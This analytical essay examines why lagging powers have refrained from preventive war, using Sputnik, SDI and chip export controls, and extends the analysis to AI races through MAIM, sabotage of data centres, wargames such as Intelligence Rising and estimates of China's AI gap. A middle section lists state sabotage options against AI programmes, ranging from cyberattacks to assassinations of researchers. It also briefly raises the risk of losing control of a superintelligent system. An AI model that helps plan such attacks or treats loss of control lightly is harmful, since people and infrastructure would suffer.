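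In 1983 the Soviet Union had no American shield to destroy, and the people who might design one worked in laboratories and companies across the United States. The case against attacking the Soviet Union in 1957 was less clear. An American military study of May 1949, described by the historian David Holloway, found that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. By 1957 the United States had hydrogen bombs and many more aircraft, so an attack could have done far more damage. But a limited raid on the R-7's launch site would have left the Soviet bombers, factories and designers in place, and probably started the larger war anyway.

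### How much does nuclear deterrence explain?

Deterrence best explains Soviet restraint. An open attack on American laboratories or launch sites would have risked nuclear retaliation, and no plausible gain from delaying SDI could have justified that risk.

Nuclear weapons also reduce the motive for preventive war. Fearon observes that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, the rising state could not exploit its new strength, and the declining state would have no need to attack early. Secure nuclear forces come close to providing this commitment. A government that can still destroy its rival's cities can refuse demands that threaten its survival, even if it has fallen far behind in satellites or chips. SDI, however, threatened this protection. If only deterrence had restrained Soviet leaders, they should have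 become more willing to use force as they came to believe SDI would work. In 1985, when the programme looked most serious, they instead chose research and arms talks.

Fear of nuclear retaliation is a weaker explanation for American restraint in 1957, when few Soviet weapons could reach America and a surprise attack might have destroyed most of those. There was still some deterrence, because a few surviving bombers could have killed millions of Americans, and Western Europe was much more exposed. But fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

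China has several hundred nuclear warheads, far fewer than the United States, and any attack on American territory would have been extremely dangerous. Whether deterrence protects Taiwan is less clear. The island has no nuclear weapons, American presidents have usually left open whether they would fight for it, and Chinese leaders might hope to blockade or invade it without starting a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons also do little to deter secret sabotage, because a threat to use them in response to a damaged machine is hard to believe.

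### Time and peaceful remedies

All three powers had some time before the leader's advantage became most dangerous to them. Soviet leaders had the most, so they could wait for their next generation of missiles and see whether Congress kept funding SDI. This fits Powell's finding that slow shifts in power are less likely to lead to war than fast ones.

The time available explains American restraint less well. The Gaither panel thought the country had less time than Eisenhower believed it had, yet it did not propose an attack. If a short deadline were enough to make leaders favour force, the panel should have been more inclined than Eisenhower to recommend one.

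China had almost no time to prepare for the October 2022 chip controls, but they did not weaken its existing ships and missiles, and their effect on future weapons would build up over years. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause preventive wars are extremely rare. The controls slowed one important part of China's economy, which was still growing overall.

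Waiting can also make a later attack harder, as Israel feared at Osirak. A delay makes peace more likely only when the lagging power expects to use the time well, which depends on the remedies it has.

The United States and the Soviet Union had the cheapest remedies. An official history from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2000) credits the Eisenhower administration with countering the danger of a missile gap without massive spending. This was easier because the gap did not exist, but dispersing bombers and keeping crews on alert would have been worthwhile even if it had. Soviet planners thought attacking a missile shield's satellites would cost far less than building a similar shield.

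Powell describes a second route to war that makes the cost of these remedies important. A state may prefer one attempt to eliminate a threat over paying forever to deter it. In his 1953 memorandum, Eisenhower feared that the cost of an indefinite arms contest might drive the country to war or dictatorship. His later insistence on a defence budget that Americans could sustain for decades therefore made living with the Soviet threat a realistic alternative to fighting.

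China's remedies were expensive and inadequate, so cheap remedies cannot explain why it did not use force. It still had no reason to prefer force, because destroying the plants on Taiwan would probably have made its own shortage worse. The calculation depends on the difference between s and a, so even a poor remedy can be better than an attack that removes none of the loss.

### Trade, morality and domestic industry

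Of the three lagging powers, only China may have been restrained by trade. A war over Taiwan would have cut it off from many of its largest customers. The United States bought little from the Soviet Union in 1957. The Soviet Union imported American grain in the 1980s, but neither economy depended heavily on the other. Neither lagging power used force in these two cases, so trade cannot be necessary for peace.

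The explanation has a problem even for China, because the American controls were the kind of cut-off that Copeland considers dangerous and so should have made China more willing to fight. A defender can answer that Chinese leaders expected most other trade to continue, as it did. But nobody can observe their expectations directly, and it is easy to infer afterwards that they were confident from the fact that they kept the peace. Monteiro and Debs make the related criticism that studies such as Copeland's do not explain how expectations of trade arise from objective features of the international system.

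Moral limits mattered in the United States, but they did not keep officials from discussing preventive war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) finds that the idea was widespread among military planners but clashed with the ideal that America never strikes first. Airpower theorists had a practical reason to reject that ideal, since no defence could stop every bomber and the surest protection was to destroy enemy aircraft before they took off. As one general put it, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." By the time of Sputnik, the government had formally rejected preventive war.

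These scruples are hard to weigh, because officials such as Nitze gave moral and practical reasons together. Eisenhower also used moral language in favor of force, when he invoked a duty to future generations in a 1953 memorandum. Moral limits on force do not explain the restraint of the other two powers well, since the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Afghanistan in 1979, and China attacked Vietnam in 1979. Their leaders may have had moral objections to starting a nuclear war, but these would be hard to distinguish from fear of the consequences.

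The last explanation is that industries and ministries profited from a long competition. The evidence is strongest for Soviet weapons designers, but American missile makers and Chinese toolmakers also gained.

These interests help to explain why governments raced but not why they ruled out force. An industry that profits from a threat can also profit from a war. In the United States, some of the air force officers who wanted more bombers were also the ones most interested in striking first. Eisenhower resisted much of the pressure for higher spending and, as far as the records show, still did not consider attacking the Soviet Union in 1957. In China, the large internet companies had a reason to want a deal on chips, but their government often overruled them.

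### Uncertainty about the rival's power

Fearon and Powell set uncertainty aside to show that war can happen without it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) bring it back in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from a state's decision to invest in weapons. If a rival can see the investment clearly, it can threaten a preventive war, and the threat is enough to stop the investment without a war. If a state can hide what it is building, it may try to finish the weapons before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern, since Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

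The American situation in 1957 came closest to the dangerous kind of uncertainty, because nobody in Washington knew how many missiles Soviet factories might produce. Aerial and satellite photographs gradually reduced this uncertainty, but better information does not always help keep the peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. If the American photographs had shown hundreds of missiles almost ready for use, they might have strengthened the case for striking first.

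SDI was a public programme, so Debs and Monteiro's mechanism would have led the Soviet Union to threaten war and the United States to hold back. No Soviet leader is known to have made such a threat, and the programme went ahead. A threat to start a nuclear war over laboratory research would have been hard to believe. Soviet leaders also had a reason to wait, because the technology might never work. Doubt about whether a visible programme will succeed usually discourages an attack, unlike doubt about a rival's hidden weapons, which can encourage one.

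China could read the export rules as soon as Washington published them, but neither government knew how much a shortage of advanced chips would weaken China in a future war. This uncertainty was more like the Soviet doubt about SDI than the American fear of hidden missiles, and it probably lowered the value of attacking.

Governments also have to judge a rival's intentions. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. The declining state can respond with limited containment short of war, which leaves the rising state less to gain from pretending to be friendly. The rising state's friendly acts then become more believable, so the declining state has less reason to attack, even if the power shift is large.

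Soviet policy in 1987 resembled this. The leadership prepared countermeasures against SDI while it negotiated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and it became less worried about American intentions as the talks progressed. Under the same model, preventive war is still possible when the two states' goals are known to be incompatible. American and Chinese aims in Taiwan may be close to that point, so the Soviet experience offers only limited reassurance about China.

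### Can peaceful cases show what prevents war?

All three cases ended without an attack, so anything the three powers had in common can look like a cause of peace. All three had large bureaucracies, for example, and nobody thinks those prevented war. The fact that all three also had nuclear weapons is therefore not enough to show that the weapons prevented it.

The comparison can still show that some conditions are not necessary for peace. Peace held in 1957 and 1983 with little trade between the rivals, and it has held since 2022 even though China has had no cheap remedy. The comparison does not show that any condition is sufficient, because another lagging power with the same weapons, time and remedies might have attacked.

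Chance makes the problem worse. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but do not determine when one will start. Whether a particular crisis ends in war can therefore depend on chance. If each of three independent confrontations had a 30 per cent chance of war, all three would end peacefully about a third of the time. So three peaceful outcomes could not rule out a high risk of war even if the cases had been picked at random, which they were not.

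Internal government documents are better evidence than the outcomes alone, because they show which objections officials raised before they knew how events would turn out. In papers from the 1950s, American officials cited retaliation, the survival of Soviet bombers, allied opposition and public opinion. These papers support several explanations, and the decisions probably did have several causes. However, officials may have recorded the reasons they thought respectable and left out others. The Soviet and Chinese records are much thinner.

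Unlike the three lagging powers, Japan chose to attack in 1941. In the calculation, a was low, s looked high and r was zero. Japan's defeat shows that leaders act on their own estimates, which may be badly wrong.

The American decision not to bomb China's nuclear programme in 1964 is the most useful comparison, because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. State Department planners still advised against an attack, because they expected little benefit from stopping the programme and doubted that bombing would be very effective.

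## Would a rival's lead in AI change the calculation?

Sputnik, SDI and the chip controls each threatened part of a rival's strength. Some researchers expect very capable AI to threaten nearly all of it, because a state could use the same systems to design weapons, break into computer networks and speed up its economy. They usually mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks (though definitions vary), or superintelligence, which far surpasses people at nearly all of them.

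### The argument that rivals would attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument starts from the possibility that a lead in AI would compound. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps build the next, a process they call intelligence recursion.

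A short lead might then matter a great deal. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another and both have progressed at the same pace. The leader's systems then become good enough to make its research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches that point, six months later, the leader has made what would once have been five years of progress. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap between their technologies is now much larger.

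The state leading in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues expect "superweapons" and compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A government that accepted this view could not count on having time to respond. Soviet designers had until the mid-1990s to prepare better missiles against SDI, but a power that fell behind in AI might have only months.

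A rival's lead in AI would be the kind of large, sudden power shift that can cause a war in Powell's theory, and the commitment problem would be severe. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that normal international pressure could not hold a state with such an advantage to its earlier promises. Chinese leaders would also know that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it thought were challenging its core interests.

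Hendrycks and colleagues add a danger that had no equivalent in the three earlier cases. The leader might lose control of its own AI, which could then threaten every country. Even a well-intentioned leader could not promise that this would never happen. Racing to build its own system would not protect a rival, because a second system would do nothing to control the first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence before it could succeed, and that this threat deters such bids. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Delaney notes that the paper makes two separate claims: that MAIM is the default state of affairs, and that governments should try to make it more stable.

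### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Fearon's theory explains how such a shift could cause a war, but he doubts that AI will produce one between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear powers could still retaliate against a rival with AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. Even enormous economic growth would not let another country conquer it. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by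 accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can hold out if it cares more.

A state with AGI could avoid nuclear retaliation only by destroying its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or stopping almost everything the rival launched afterwards. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. Suppose the rival has 300 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰), and on average three would survive. An AI system might predict better odds, but nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so a leader would have little basis for trusting the prediction.

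The rival would also adapt. It could build decoys, keep bombers in the air or hide weapons in remote places. Fearon reports a suggestion to put missile submarines in inland lakes, such as Lake Qinghai in China, if AI ever made them easy to find in the oceans. To guard against a cyberattack on the networks that carry launch orders, which might look easier than finding every launcher, Fearon proposes isolating those networks more strictly. He adds that such an attack would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

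A near-perfect defence looks even harder to build. Missiles can change course at random, and decoys give the defender more objects to track, much as Soviet designers planned in the 1980s. A country facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle small nuclear bombs across a border or send them into a harbour by underwater drone. Concern about American missile defences has apparently contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a fast, very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

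Fearon also objects to the way people argue about superintelligence. People who assume it could do anything the laws of physics allow can invent a threat that defeats every response, such as AI that controls the minds of a country's leaders. If that were a realistic prospect, racing to build it would make little sense, because no government, including one's own, could be trusted with such power. He suggests asking what superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict which of two lines of attack a general would choose if the general privately tossed a coin to decide.

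He makes a strong case that AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another, but it does not rule out serious losses short of conquest. He accepts that AI could greatly improve the targeting of conventional weapons, which might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state safe from invasion could still lose one such dispute after another, which is what a declining power fears in his own theory.

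Timing is another weakness, because AI might improve the odds of a first strike against a country's existing nuclear forces before the country could hide its weapons better or build more. Fearon thinks a planned attack during that interval is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, but that fear would be a motive for preemptive attack and could arise whichever side was ahead.

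### What leaders would have to believe

Governments may act on beliefs that Fearon considers wrong. Mueller, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' expectations of AI matter more for peace than its real abilities. He advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to a nervous rival. But he doubts that the US government could do much about such overselling, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make large claims that attract investment.

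Even if China's leaders believed in the power of AI, they would not necessarily attack. They might prefer the "fast follower" strategy that Mueller describes, or doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. On that timetable, a follower would have a reasonable chance of catching up.

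Two other contributors to the volume disagree about whether faster progress would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger would be a long period in which nobody knew how close a rival was to AGI, so a quick and open race could prevent miscalculation. Miles Brundage thinks racing is itself the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Debs and Monteiro's finding that hidden weapons programmes invite attack partly supports Kreps. But better information would calm a government only if it showed that the rival was not about to gain a decisive advantage.

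Burdette and Demelash offer a framework for judging when the pressure to attack would be greatest. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables from a later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

- The expected power shift matters most if leaders think that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The pressure is greater still if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to reach AGI to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging power may feel that it has time to catch up.
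- The effectiveness of an attack depends on what the attacker could destroy. A programme that relies on a few enormous data centres presents obvious targets, while one with many protected sites and spare capacity does not.
- The cost of an attack includes the danger of a general war. Leaders might gamble if they thought they could stop AGI without starting a war that would ruin them just as surely as their rival's success.
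- The perceived inevitability of conflict is how strongly leaders expect the rival to attack them, or to make extreme demands, once it is stronger. A government that expects neither has little reason to fight early.

After considering three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This fits the peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes, in which the stronger side usually tried to stop a weaker one from catching up. The first state with AGI might also expect its new capabilities to protect it from retaliation, an advantage a lagging power would lack. If this is right, a power that falls behind in AI is more likely to suffer a preventive attack than to launch one.

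Clark concludes from the framework that officials need to understand what AI might do, but that persuading them it will be overwhelmingly powerful could make an attack more likely.

### The attack-or-wait calculation with AI

In the earlier calculation, attacking is the better choice when

P × V × (s − a) > r × K

As before, P is the chance of a ruinous loss and V is its size. An attack would remove a share s of that loss, and peaceful remedies would remove a share a. The chance of nuclear retaliation is r, and the harm it would do is K. In the example of an ordinary technological lead, the left side was 2 and the right side was 50.

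A government that accepted the argument for MAIM would use very different numbers, such as P = 0.8, V = 500, s = 0.6 and a = 0.1, with r still at 0.1 and K at 500. The left side is then 0.8 × 500 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 200. The right side is still 50, so attacking is now much better than restraint. But if an attack would remove only a fifth of the loss (s = 0.2), the left side falls to 40 and restraint is better again.

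The left side is a hundred times as large as in the ordinary example, because P is four times as high, V is five times as high, and the gap between s and a is five times as wide. Without the wider gap, the left side would reach only 40. So a government could be fairly sure that its rival's AI would bring disaster and still do better by racing than by attacking, as long as racing worked nearly as well.

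| Change to the AI example | P × V × (s − a) | r × K | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | Attack |
| An attack removes less of the loss (s = 0.2) | 40 | 50 | Restraint |
| Peaceful remedies remove more of it (a = 0.5) | 40 | 50 | Restraint |
| The loss is smaller (V = 100) | 40 | 50 | Restraint |
| A ruinous outcome is less likely (P = 0.1) | 25 | 50 | Restraint |
| Nuclear retaliation is more likely (r = 0.5) | 200 | 250 | Restraint |

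All the numbers are invented, but they show how many things a government must believe at once before an open attack makes sense. Changing any one of the five values far enough reverses the result.

Fearon's argument mainly affects V, the loss from a rival's dominance in AI. Setting V at 500, the same as K, means assuming that this loss would be as bad as nuclear retaliation. If a working nuclear deterrent still protects a country from conquest, the loss should be smaller, and a V of 100 is low enough to make restraint the better choice.

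A P of 0.8 also requires high confidence. A government would have to be about 93 per cent sure of each of the three points that Patell and Guest expect a rival to doubt: that a decisive lead is possible, that the leader will get it and that the leader would abuse it (0.93³ is roughly 0.8). Delaney gives one reason to doubt that the United States would intend to attack even with a decisive advantage, which is that it could still suffer serious losses in winning, especially if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. The danger that the leader loses control of its AI would push P back up, because that danger does not depend on anyone's intentions.

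### What would change the numbers?

Copies of a finished AI model would lower s. Engineers can copy a model's parameters like any other file. At one byte each, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk drive. A developer that keeps copies in several places could lose a data centre and still run the model elsewhere, if it had enough chips. An attack would do more damage before training was complete, but at that stage the attacker would be less sure that the model would be dangerous.

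The number and protection of data centres matter for the same reason. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that advanced computing is still concentrated in relatively few places and fairly easy to sabotage. The leader could move its work underground or train models across many sites, but that would take time and money. Data centres have already been targeted in war, when Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

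Mazarr and Delaney may both be right, because an attack could delay a programme without ending it. A six-month delay might let a country six months behind catch up, but it would do little for one five years behind. However, a country only six months behind also has the best prospects of catching up peacefully, so s and a would both be high and the difference between them might be small.

Faster AI-led research makes the leader more likely to gain a decisive advantage, which raises P, and harder to catch, which lowers a.

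A rapid rise in the share of research that AI does would make intelligence recursion more plausible, but research would not speed up in proportion to that share. If AI did its share instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, a share of 25 per cent would make research 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times as fast. A share of 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast, and 99 per cent a hundred times. In this simple model, most of the acceleration comes as the share approaches 100 per cent, so a lagging power that looked only at early gains in speed could overestimate how much time it had left.

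Real research would also have to wait for experiments and for scarce chips. Mazarr expects progress towards superintelligence to come in many small steps and to be uneven across fields, partly because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must make the resulting goods. Fearon notes that an army must make thousands of practical decisions to turn a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a working force. These delays would give a rival time to respond even if AI research itself became very fast.

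Theft and imitation would raise a. Delaney suggests that a follower might never fall far behind if it could keep stealing model weights during a period of rapid progress. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and cite DeepSeek as evidence that China is keeping up. But a follower that stole the weights would still need chips to run them, and if it were short of computing power, it could run fewer copies of the same model and so get less research out of it.

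Better security at American laboratories could therefore have mixed effects. It would keep hackers out, which would make sabotage harder and lower s. It would also prevent theft, one of China's best alternatives to an attack, and so lower a. An open missile strike would be no harder than before, so the main effect might be to make that kind of attack more tempting.

Negotiation would probably be a weaker remedy than it was for the Soviet Union. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost identical. To check that a country was keeping an agreement, inspectors would have to examine code and data that would also reveal its economic and military secrets. Inspectors of nuclear power plants learn much less about a country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that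 make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, but such standards would do little to slow a race for a general-purpose system.

### Sabotage short of war

Nuclear deterrence is much less useful against quiet sabotage. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of models;
- unattributed sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections;
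- frequent assassinations of leading researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies;
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across the United States.

He thinks China would be far more likely to choose the milder actions. A state can also continue racing while it carries them out, so sabotage is worth considering even if it removes only a little of the danger. In the AI example, suppose sabotage removes an extra 5 per cent of the loss, beyond what racing achieves. The gain is 0.8 × 500 × 0.05, or 20. If the chance of nuclear retaliation is one in a hundred, the expected loss from retaliation is 5. Sabotage remains worthwhile until that chance reaches one in 25.

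Lesser forms of retaliation might matter more. The United States could respond with sabotage of its own, tighten its security or cut off the chips that China still gets from abroad. Mueller doubts that a threat to respond in kind would deter a state that was losing the race, because it might gladly accept a smaller loss to inflict a larger one on its opponent. A threat of much harsher punishment is hard to believe when the original attack was small, and the victim can't carry it out without knowing whom to blame. Defences help, but an attack that takes few resources may be worth trying even if it has little chance of success. The main limit on sabotage is that an operation small enough to hide may also do little damage.

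Hendrycks and colleagues have a more ambitious goal for the threat of sabotage. They want it to stop a rival from trying to build superintelligence alone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized this idea soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr's later essay summarizes their objections. They argued that a government would rarely know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. A rival that had already reached superintelligence might be able to block the attack. Each side would therefore watch the other obsessively, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

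Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. MAIM works only if a first strike would disable the other side's programme. This is a serious objection to the claim that MAIM would be stable, since each government would have a reason to act before its rival could protect its data centres. It is a weaker objection to MAIM as a prediction, because governments sometimes do destabilizing things.

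Delaney defends parts of the idea, arguing that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia, for example, does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful. China could also begin with small attacks and increase the pressure gradually, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time for negotiation. This would work only if the United States recognized the attacks as Chinese, so China would lose the protection of secrecy.

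Delaney estimates the odds by dividing the argument into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that Chinese leaders will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave them almost powerless. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that they will use sabotage or attack to delay American development by at least six months. He gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this happens.

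The first two figures alone imply a 42 per cent chance that China would carry out damaging attacks, which seems far from Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war. The estimates differ partly because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which might never lead to war. Both estimates are judgements, and sabotage could be fairly likely even if open war is not.

Shared dangers might give rivals a reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games. Cooperation to limit the spread of the technology becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or a system that does not follow its makers' intentions. In practice, both governments would have to recognize those risks.

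### Reassuring a lagging power

Several proposals aim to make an attack less attractive without relying on threats. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make public pledges and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI systems follow. They think a rival would find such commitments hard to believe if it was certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power. A rival with realistic doubts would need less reassurance, and one that expected to catch up would need the promise to hold only until then. Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, protection against attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller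 (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing new defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. Resilience lowers s even if the rival distrusts every promise. But it could alarm a rival that had been counting on sabotage as a last resort, so it would work best if the leader introduced it before its lead looked decisive.

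## What do exercises and present conduct suggest about a lagging AI power?

No government has yet seen a rival come within weeks of a decisive lead in AI, so researchers have used tabletop exercises to study how one might behave. Officials and experts form small teams that play governments or companies, and a facilitator decides the results of their moves. China's actual conduct is also evidence, since its best models have trailed American ones for years.

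### The runner-up in Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of the paper's authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A game took about four and a half hours, and each turn covered two years. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams chose their moves at the same time, making some in secret, and decided how to split their research between making AI more capable and making it safe. The most advanced AI in the game could change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deployed it rolled dice to find out whether it was safe.

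The facilitators mostly describe how often players made each choice in words, without exact counts.

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other | Almost always, when research was public |
| Governments or companies stole AI models or research secrets | One of the commonest moves across all the games |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few" games |
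| China seized the chip plants on Taiwan | About a third of the most recent games |
| Governments agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly | Few games, and players often broke the agreement |
| Someone used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delayed its most advanced AI because of safety fears | Never |

The runner-up's attacks included sabotage as well as military force. In one example, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is close to building the most advanced AI and launch a cyber operation to halt the work or steal it.

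The players' reasons for attacking closely match the commitment problem. The trailing side felt justified in attacking because no treaty protected its independence after the leader deployed its AI. The facilitators came to see such a treaty as critical, but they could not say what would stop the winner from breaking it. Talks that began near the end of a game, under time pressure, usually failed.

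Theft had less predictable effects. Delaney suggests that a follower could stay close by stealing, which implies that theft might make an attack unnecessary. In the late stages of the games, one side often led in AI and the other in cyber power, and a successful theft could lead to negotiations or to a rapid exchange of attacks. Theft may calm the follower but give the leader, which has just lost its advantage, a reason to act.

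### RAND's exercises

RAND has run a larger series with American policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages about 13 players per run. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise, in which China suddenly takes the lead in AI for cyber operations.

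*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots. The players advise the US president at a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company that has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI asks for government support. The United States may already be ahead, so the players are mainly responding to the fear of being overtaken.

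The players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about the safety of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

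Many of the proposals were ordinary ways to race, such as investing more, loosening energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive government data. The players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage was real. In the attack-or-wait calculation, believing in such an advantage raises V, the expected loss, and lowers a, because catching up matters little once the race is over. The exercise suggests that advisers with the same briefing could put very different numbers into that calculation.

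There may soon be an exercise on the use of force. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American policymakers hold one to work out when and how they would try to block a Chinese AGI programme. It also advises them to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That would make the United States a fast follower, using methods it now accuses China of using.

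### How the games may mislead

Exercises like these are better evidence of how people reason than of how often governments would attack. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, calls for more games run like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs to test a hypothesis. Intelligence Rising was mainly a teaching game. Its facilitators had helped design it, often decided on the spot what a move would achieve, and completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games.

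The rules may also have encouraged the runner-up to attack. The game had a defined final level of AI, while Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that real AI development has no obvious threshold at which to strike. The game also ended soon after someone reached that level, so a team that started a war on the last turn did not have to play out the consequences. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games, which no government has done since 1945. The extreme scenario may partly explain this, but the nuclear use is still a good reason not to treat the results as probabilities.

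The players were also unusual. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. People with these backgrounds are probably more inclined than most officials to believe that a lead in AI could be decisive.

Most players came from Europe and the United States, and none of the in-person games took place in China. Many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Even so, they usually portrayed the Chinese government as more consistent than the American one and at least as careful about safety. These portrayals are better evidence of Western experts' expectations than of how Beijing would act.

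In the think tank CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026, an AI agent represented China and played against members of two US House of Representatives committees. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. This method relies less on Western players' guesses about how China would act, but an agent trained on past hacking may be too inclined to choose hacking.

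### How far behind are Chinese models?

American companies have built every leading model since 2023, as measured by Epoch AI's capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other measures suggested that the gap was narrowing for much of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall in performance at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent in April, citing Stanford's AI Index. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

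The newest estimate is worse for China. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. He cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

A small difference in test scores can hide a larger difference in error rates. If the best American model scores 90 out of 100 on a test and a Chinese model scores 3 per cent less, or 87.3, the Chinese model makes 27 per cent more mistakes. This matters in a long task, where one mistake can ruin the result. These comparisons also leave out systems that companies have built but not released, which may be further apart.

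China's emphasis on open models helps its developers stay competitive. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it, so a Chinese company can win users abroad without supplying all the computing power. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models, so their lag was probably near the low end of its historical range at times this year.

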